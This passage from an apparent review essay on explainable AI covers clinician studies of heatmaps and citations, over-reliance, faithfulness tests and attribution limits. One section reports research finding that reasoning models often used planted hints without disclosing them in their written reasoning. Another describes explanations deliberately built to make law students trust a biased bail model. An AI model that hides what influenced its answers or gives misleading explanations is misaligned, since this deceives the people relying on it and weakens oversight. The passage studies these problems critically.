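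The second count is misleading, because some of the benefit came from the AI's predictions and not from the explanations. One of the reviewers' examples of a benefit is a 2024 experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the six points gained. The remaining gain of 0.8 points, or one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, was not statistically significant.

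Surgeons saw the heatmap last, so even this small gain could have come from looking at the scan again. When the heatmaps did lead surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided order effects by showing one group predictions alone and another group predictions with explanations. The 31 medical geneticists looked at photographs of 18 children and decided whether each had one of five genetic syndromes or none, first without help and then after seeing the AI's output. The explanations were a saliency map and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 12 and wrong about six.

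| Average change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| AI was right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| AI was wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |

The AI helped both groups overall, though it was wrong one time in three and would probably have helped more if it had been more accurate. The explanations made no significant difference. With 18 people in one group and 13 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm, but nothing in these figures suggests that explanations protected the geneticists from wrong predictions.

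The explanations may have affected the geneticists' confidence more than their diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with explanations and by 0.06 without them. When it was right, confidence rose more with explanations. A designer would want this pattern, but the differences were small and did not lead to better diagnoses. A map can make a geneticist doubt the AI's answer without showing which syndrome the child has instead.

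Ud Din and colleagues' review shows how little evidence there is. The typical study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about three in five studies as being at high risk of bias, including every study with fewer than ten clinicians. But the review's verdicts on individual studies need checking. The reviewers describe the study by Sümer and colleagues as finding high satisfaction with the explanations, while Sümer and colleagues report that participants liked the predictions and were sceptical of the explanations.

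More detailed explanations can also do harm. In a breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. They diagnosed less accurately with the detailed explanations than with the AI's answer alone, and found them harder to understand. The reviewers rate this study among the more reliable.

### When the advice is wrong

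Only six of the 51 studies were designed to test whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a wrong prediction. Two reported a benefit, and both used similar cases or contrasting arguments as explanations instead of an ordinary heatmap.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence on over-reliance. The researchers asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, which gave 2,760 decisions in all. Radiologists saw a suggested rating for each breast, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong. Radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

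Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. The 50-point gap may exaggerate the suggestions' influence, because the study had no control group without AI and the cases with wrong suggestions could have been harder. But case difficulty alone does not easily explain why the radiologists' errors usually went in the same direction as the AI's, or why their average errors were largest where the AI's were largest.

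One part of the experiment compared radiologists who saw no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap with a chart of case attributes such as the shape and margin of a mass. The three groups' error rates did not differ significantly. The experiment had seven groups, so this comparison probably involved only about 40 of the 92 radiologists. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand to show the areas most likely to look suspicious. The result therefore applies to plausible-looking maps and does not show whether a faithful map of a real model would have exposed the model's mistakes.

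In a simulated intensive care ward, doctors noticed bad advice from an AI, but apparently not by studying the explanations. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) gave 19 doctors a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then saw a fictional AI's recommendation beside four explanations, including similar training cases and the importance of each measurement, and could change their doses.

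Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The review therefore goes too far in saying the study "demonstrated" no extra attention to explanations.

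The doctors rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 out of 4, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, also found no difference in attention to explanations. Doctors in that study stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones but let some unsafe ones through, and encouragement from a colleague persuaded a minority to follow them.

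A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), suggests that even citations, which doctors have good reason to trust, can make them more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. In the study, 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, a citation reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

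The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as sounding more authoritative, so the citations might not explain the whole effect. A citation gives doctors something to check, which a heatmap often does not, but the figures suggest that many physicians accepted citations without checking them.

Heatmaps also did badly in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). Physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other format. A box around the suspicious area combined with a written report did best, but 32% of diagnoses made with it were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so the ranking of the formats could change with other images.

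Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites work by Cabitza and colleagues which found that doctors using AI as a second opinion went wrong more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Radiologists in the mammogram study also rejected good advice. In 46% of the cases where they rated a breast as more suspicious than it was, they had looked at a correct suggestion and departed from it. They were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had followed every suggestion. An explanation that only made them trust the AI less could have made their overall results worse.

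### Use with real patients

Experiments can exaggerate the influence of AI, because participants know that someone is studying how they respond to it. Observing doctors at work would help, but few researchers have done so. Ud Din and colleagues count four prospective deployments in one part of their review, but elsewhere in it they call one of the four the only such study. The discrepancy may arise because the four are a loose group that includes "near-real" patient encounters.

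*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) did not measure whether emergency physicians changed their diagnoses after seeing heatmaps, although the review singles it out as evidence that they did not. During the first wave of the pandemic, two emergency departments in California gave doctors coloured overlays on chest X-rays showing the probability of pneumonia at each point. The researchers then asked 45 doctors three short questions about individual X-rays and collected 202 responses.

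In 41 responses (20%), doctors said that the overlay had contributed to a decision. The decision concerned the treatment plan in 12 of these responses, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in six, with some responses covering more than one. Several doctors reported that the overlay had led them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive. The study contradicts the claim that nothing changed, but it does not establish a benefit, because it relied on voluntary self-reports, had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy.

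The study is also weak evidence about explanations of any kind, because the overlay showed the model's answer, which was the estimated probability of pneumonia at each point. The review incorrectly describes the overlay as a Grad-CAM map of how the model reached its answer. The researchers showed the overlay instead of a single number so that doctors would interpret it alongside the rest of the patient's condition.

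Liu, Zhou and colleagues had a better result with a system that helped clinicians at three centres grade narrowing of the carotid artery, the main artery in the neck, from ultrasound videos. The system showed explanations in real time, and the reviewers report a significant improvement in diagnosis. Results from three centres are less likely to depend on the habits of one department. But the reviewers credit the improvement to the system as a whole, so it may have come mainly from the predictions rather than the explanations, as it did with the neurosurgeons.

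### Studies in which explanations helped

Some small studies report much larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Despite the many images, these figures describe only three radiologists, and others might respond differently.

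The order of the readings matters even more, because the radiologists saw the heatmap only when they viewed each scan for the second time. They may have been faster and more accurate partly because they had already seen the scan. The heatmap also showed where the AI had found something suspicious, and a simple box around the same area might have helped just as much.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports an improvement among four radiologists who classified 200 cropped mammograms as benign or malignant. Their experience ranged from two and a half to 20 years, but four people are too few to separate the effect of experience from individual differences. They also had no clinical information about the patients, which may have made the AI more helpful than it would be in a clinic.

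*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* had a large sample, but the researchers tested only correct advice. An explanation that made people more likely to agree with the advice would raise accuracy in this study, even if it made them just as likely to accept wrong advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback from an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a real hospital. Ninety-four radiographers and students each looked for injuries in three sets of arm or hand X-rays. They saw a heatmap first and then the AI's yes-or-no answer. This feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an injury. Participants trusted the AI less by the end, which was sensible given its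 record.

Other results suggest that the type of explanation and the doctor's experience both matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with local explanations, based on features of the image, than with global ones, based on typical cases. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is good. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

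### Why medical knowledge may not be enough

The result for experts fits one simple explanation of the disappointing findings, that specialists already know where to look. A heatmap over an abnormal patch of lung gives an experienced radiologist little new information, but it could help a less experienced clinician who might have missed the patch. This could explain why the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from a map after seeing the prediction, but not the results with the biased models, whose maps highlighted places where no clinician would look for pneumonia.

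Lack of time probably contributes. In the mammogram study, radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but kept it open for 13% of the examination, or roughly ten seconds. They looked at the chart of case attributes for more than two seconds in 9% of cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly. A heatmap rarely does this, because the doctor still has to interpret the X-ray underneath. But noticing that a map covers the bones takes only a moment, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason people missed it.

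Doctors also consider the whole patient, while a heatmap covers only a single image. A doctor with a feverish, breathless patient may treat the AI's prediction as one more sign of pneumonia and pay little attention to how the model reached it. This is a serious mistake when the model has used evidence the doctor has already taken into account.

Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, which is odds of 3 to 7, and that being over 80 multiplies the odds by 1.5. A doctor who knows that a patient is over 80 would put the probability at about 39%. The AI then reports a high likelihood of pneumonia. If the doctor takes this as new evidence from the lungs that triples the odds, the probability rises to 66%. But if the model is biased and has only inferred the patient's age from the bones, the doctor has counted age twice, and the probability should still be 39%. Nobody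 has tested whether Jabbour's participants reasoned this way, but it would fit their tendency to diagnose conditions that patients did not have.

To catch this error, the doctor would have to know that a model can estimate age from bone density and use it as a shortcut. Medical training teaches doctors where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, but not which accidental patterns a model might learn from X-rays. A doctor who doesn't know about these patterns could mistake highlighted bones for a harmless quirk of the software. In the University of Michigan article, Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand "what the explanation is communicating".

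A general warning may not fill this gap. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some of the radiologists in their study a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, and it made no significant difference to their errors. A specific warning that a model may be judging patients by their age might work better. But a hospital could give that warning only after someone had found the fault, and it would then do better to correct the model or stop using it.

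## Keeping a familiar explanation true to the model

An explanation that misdescribes the model can still seem right to readers if it matches what they already believe. For example, a refusal letter that mentions the job title will seem sensible to an applicant who assumes that lenders care about it, even if the model never receives it. A doctor who looks closely at a heatmap of the bones can at least see that it is odd.

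Experts' expectations can cause the same problem. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, using a method related to SHAP that scores pairs of facts as well as single ones. One patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would not see this as a reason to give less insulin, but the original explanation scored it as one. After the researchers built a medical rule into the explanation software, it scored the same pair of facts as a reason to give more insulin.

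The rule changed the explanation but not the network. The software estimates contributions from samples, so the original sign may have been an estimation error that the rule corrected. But if the network actually recommended less insulin for this pattern, the new explanation hides a dangerous fault from the people best able to catch it.

The software looks for the contributions that minimise a total of this form:

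misfit to the network's output + λ × violation of the medical rules

The number λ sets the strength of the rules. In a simplified version, suppose the network lowers the dose by 1 unit for some pattern and the rule forbids negative effects. If the explanation reports an effect of *a*, the total is (*a* + 1)² + λ(−*a*) for negative *a*, which is smallest at *a* = −1 + λ/2. The reported effect is −1 with no rule, −0.5 when λ is 1, and zero when λ is 2. As the rule gets stronger, doctors learn less about a network that breaks it.

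Three specialists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases. The share of items with a relevant fact and the right direction of effect rose from 63.3% to 79.8%. But the specialists used medical knowledge to judge which direction was right, so these figures measure how plausible the explanations are. The share could have risen just as much if the network had ignored medical knowledge.

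### Fit the user, correct the user or simplify the model

The best argument for fitting an explanation to its reader is that people may reject a true explanation that contradicts what they believe. They may then doubt the model or the explanation and make up a different account of the model's behaviour, which Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, call rationalisation. An accurate explanation can therefore leave the reader with a false belief. Naveed and colleagues had a similar concern when they built explanations of fake reviews from shoppers' own cues.

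An explanation should use familiar words and begin with what the reader cares about, but it should not change which facts affected the output or in which direction. A lender can write "missed payments" instead of a variable name and stay faithful to the model, but it cannot add the applicant's job title if the model did not use it.

Correcting users can teach them things they did not expect, which are often what they most need to learn. For example, an explanation limited to their expectations would leave out a model's use of age as a shortcut for pneumonia. Sevastjanova and El-Assady accept that an accurate explanation may have to change the reader's mental model, and propose doing this gradually while checking what the person has understood. People are busy and may not cooperate, but Xuan and colleagues had some success with a chatbot that pointed out users' particular mistakes.

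In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the conflict by using a model simple enough to show directly. Rudin argues that a separate explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that simple models are much less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan records, they often predict about as well as complex ones.

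The usual reply is that transparent models often lack the capacity for data as detailed as images, as Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. People can also misuse a simple model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. In a 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, participants drew unsupported conclusions even from a short decision tree.

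Rudin's proposal removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but people can still misread a faithful one. For a lender with six facts about each applicant, a simple model seems like the right default, and the lender should have to show that a complex one is accurate enough to justify the added complexity. For X-rays, there may be no simple model worth using.

### When people see a misleading explanation

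An experiment about bail shows how persuasive a familiar but misleading explanation can be. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to judge whether release would be risky. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

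They also wrote three other lists of rules as explanations of the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Same prediction as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
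| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can make the same predictions as the model while using different facts, because facts about people are correlated. If two facts always rise and fall together, a rule based on one gives exactly the same predictions as a rule based on the other, so an explanation can match the model every time and still name the wrong fact. A high rate of matching predictions is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, though developers often use it as the main test.

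Each group had only about ten students, but a difference between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be chance. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. To mislead people, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked users which facts they expected and had software favour explanations containing those facts. This method should worry designers, because a designer with good intentions who fits an explanation to users' mental models could do much the same.

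Six other students could explore several explanations of the bail model, including how it treated different races and genders, and only one of them would have trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this remedy works, but it makes sense that an explanation that omits race is less likely to mislead someone who can ask about it.

Misleading explanations increased trust in the bail experiment, but explanations that look wrong have a different effect. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people reviewed videos with the help of software that recognises activities. Those who saw untruthful explanations performed worse than those who saw accurate ones or none, and agreed with the software less. The results may differ because people watching a video can notice when an explanation doesn't match what is on the screen,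 while the law students in the bail experiment had nothing to compare theirs with.

He and colleagues also tested obviously wrong explanations. Eight doctors chose insulin doses without help, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommendation and an explanation. With genuine explanations, their average error fell from 1.14 units without help to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with both. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

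In ten cases, the researchers replaced the genuine explanation with a shuffled one that attached contributions to the wrong facts, and experts checked that the result was not medically plausible. The shuffled explanations helped less than the genuine ones and sometimes did harm, especially for the junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may mean only that doctors reasonably became less confident when they saw nonsense. With ten cases and four junior doctors, the experiment cannot show how large the harm would be elsewhere.

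The medical rules could produce an explanation that experts find plausible even though the network does something else, and neither of these studies covers that case. The bail experiment comes closer, and most people in it were fooled.

### Checks to run before users see anything

Users cannot be relied on to notice when an explanation doesn't match the model, so developers have to test the explanation method against the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Developers replace the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of its output should change.

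For a model that calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. To test whether the same holds for a deep network, researchers can randomise all the weights at once, randomise one layer after another until all are random, or randomise a single layer and keep the others. A related test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. If the explanation maps for the two networks look alike, they cannot depend much on what either network learned about the labels.

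*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed, even though they score well on other measures. Guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of objects, which is probably why people find it convincing, but a map that mostly traces edges can look excellent whatever the network has learned.

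However, whether a method passes this test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version. When a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing proves even less, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

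Developers can run a harder test by planting a cue in the training data that gives away the answer, confirming that the model has learned to use it, and checking whether the explanation reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on the background of photographs. The attribution methods they tested could reveal this reliance, but people who saw the attribution maps still judged each model mainly by its predictions.

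In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues made the test more realistic by assuming that the user does not know which cue to look for. The methods then did badly, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also wrongly suggested that a model relied on the cue. A lender that plants a cue in its own data should also train a model on data without the cue, and check that the method does not flag the cue in both models.

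Developers can also run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results, which will often differ. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The researchers measured disagreement by comparing the lists of top features from six methods, including the features' order and signs. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, usually fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in two lists. Agreement looked better for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features, partly because the researchers compared the top five, and any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated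 gradients and SmoothGrad produced almost unrelated rankings of individual pixels (0.001).

In a follow-up survey, about two dozen researchers and practitioners described how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. It is better to check first whether the methods measure the same thing. In the earlier points example, having one loan contributes negatively to an applicant's score, but taking out another would raise it. A method that compares people and one that measures the effect of a small change should therefore give opposite signs, and both are right. Methods that agree may still misrepresent the model, because similar methods can share a fault.

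### What attributions cannot settle

Some disagreements cannot be resolved within attribution itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a *linear* method bases each feature's contribution on that feature's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

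Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature changes within some range around the present case. The user may apply any rule, however clever, but can look only at the attributions for this case. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all the models that behave one way, and specificity its lowest chance among those that behave the other way. The theorem states that

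sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a feature or ignoring it. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range and that the model could have almost any shape there, as an ordinary neural network can.

Three invented models that score applicants on income alone show why. The baseline consists of four equally common incomes, and the applicant earns £25,000.

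| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 29 | 33 | 29 |
| £25,000 (the applicant) | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| £30,000 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| £60,000 | 87 | 87 | 47 |
| Average score | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Contribution of income | −14 | −14 | −4 |

Models A and B assign the same contribution to the applicant's income, but raising that income to £30,000 would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C would give the applicant the same score at any income up to £30,000, yet they assign different contributions to the applicant's income because they score richer people differently.

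The theorem is about guarantees, so attributions might still work well for the models people actually build. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The result also has exceptions. All these methods describe a linear model correctly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change.

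Running the model again with changed inputs does work. For ten features, the researchers calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. An ICE curve applies the same idea to one feature, and a lender can compute it in moments.

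*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left open. SHAP values fail this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients fail it for smooth functions in general. Both pass once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that the tree has a limited depth.

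Günther and colleagues also found that guarantees make explanations more informative. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest accepted applicant, the reader knows that everyone closer would also be refused. Without that guarantee, it reveals nothing about a complex model beyond that one applicant's acceptance. Likewise, a rule such as "applicants with no missed payments and an income above £40,000 pass" is informative if it has no exceptions. If it holds for 95% of such applicants, and the model may be arbitrarily complex, it doesn't establish the decision for any particular applicant. Lenders' software usually searches for a good counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so the letter should not imply that no smaller change would be enough.

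Correlated features can make even simple models hard to explain accurately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail with just one group of correlated features, and that scoring the group as a whole can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and rent rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on rent. The ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid this choice by ranking the two features as tied, or by reporting them together as "income and housing costs".

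Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a broader objection in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They proved that, for any number of yes-or-no features, Shapley values misrank the features' importance in some models, where importance means a role in the logical rules that guarantee the prediction. People can still use SHAP to compare an applicant with the average one, but they should not use it to find out which facts were enough to cause the refusal.

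### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent, familiar explanation for almost anything, and it rarely looks strange in the way a heatmap sometimes does. Sevastjanova and El-Assady point out that people understand language intuitively and seldom think about how, so they readily fill gaps in an explanation with their own interpretation. They also claim that language models learn only the form of language and not its meaning. Many researchers would dispute that claim, but the warning about how people read explanations does not depend on it.

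The risk depends on whether the language model made the decision it is explaining. If ordinary software has calculated a loan applicant's counterfactual and the language model only puts it into words, a second program can check each number in the letter. But if the language model made the decision itself, as ChatGPT did with the fake reviews, there is no calculation to compare with the stated reasons.

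Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Those steps can influence the answer, so they are more likely to be faithful than reasons written afterwards. But a model can use information without writing about it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

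Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, and often included a detailed argument for the hinted answer. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test also covers only cues that researchers planted, so it cannot show how often a model leaves out influences that nobody thought of.

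Readers are poorly placed to notice when an explanation leaves something out. Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite experiments by Lai and Tan in which even random heatmaps over text increased people's trust in a model's predictions. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. If unfaithful reasoning is longer and readers trust longer explanations, they may trust the wrong explanations most, though no one seems to have combined the two results in one experiment.

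A lender can run the planted-cue test on its own system. Because a language model may answer the same request differently each time, the lender could submit the same application 100 times with one neighbourhood and 100 times with another. Suppose the model refuses 20 applications from the first neighbourhood and 45 from the second, and only three of the refusal letters mention where the applicant lives. Most of the letters leave out something that affected the decision, however reasonable each one sounds. Instructing the model to mention the neighbourhood would not solve this, since it could then do so in every letter, even to applicants who would have been refused anywhere.

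## Designing explanations that users can check and question

A lender that has tested its explanations against its model can truthfully tell applicants how it reached their scores, but applicants can't tell from those explanations whether the scores were right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

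In one example, an AI says that a maze has a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall, which is much less work than finding a route.

Such checking can produce *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person recognises every correct answer from the AI and solves the remaining problems alone, the pair will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

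Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, all of which showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed it, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. For example, they classed written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems, and someone else might have classified them differently.

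In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). Another study cited there found that showing people part of a solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers, and that showing the complete solution worked even better.

Checking an explanation can often confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws a route, a person can confirm the answer by seeing that the route reaches an exit without crossing a wall. If the route does cross a wall, the answer may still be right, because there may be another way out. The explanation a person needs also depends on the question. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, a route to that exit is little help, because the person needs to compare the shortest routes to all three.

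Most decisions that researchers study are harder to check than a solution to a maze. When someone applies for a loan, for example, nobody can verify that they will default. An explanation can still let people check some of the information behind the prediction. The applicant can verify that the lender has the right income on file, and a loan officer can verify that a missed payment happened.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since a correct route through the maze is useful however the AI found it. This makes sense for someone who only wants the right answer, but an applicant contesting a refusal needs to know what the lender's model did.

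### Harder cases for the theory

Many of the physicians who gave up correct answers when a language model added a citation apparently didn't check the citation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reported a better result for fact-checking. About two-thirds of participants opened all the available documents, and access to them helped people evaluate the AI's output successfully, whatever kind of explanation came with it. The documents opened next to the claim, so nobody had to follow a link to another site. Evidence that takes several clicks to reach may go unread, even if it makes a claim checkable in principle.

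Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In one, people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. In the other, people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions for both tasks so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

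The visual puzzles were tested on 100 people, 20 in each group. Those working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option made no significant difference. People who read explanations written by a language model corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, but the groups were too small to show that this was worse than in the other groups. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

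The LSAT results were very different.

| What people saw (20 per group) | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

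Only the people who read the language model's explanations scored above the AI's 60%, and even they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier study of logic questions, which Fok and Weld had classed among those where people could not verify the answer. Either that classification was wrong, or the language model's explanations were easier to check than the experts'. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how people used the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which is true. It also had no group working without the AI, so it does not establish complementary performance, where people and the AI do better together than either does alone.

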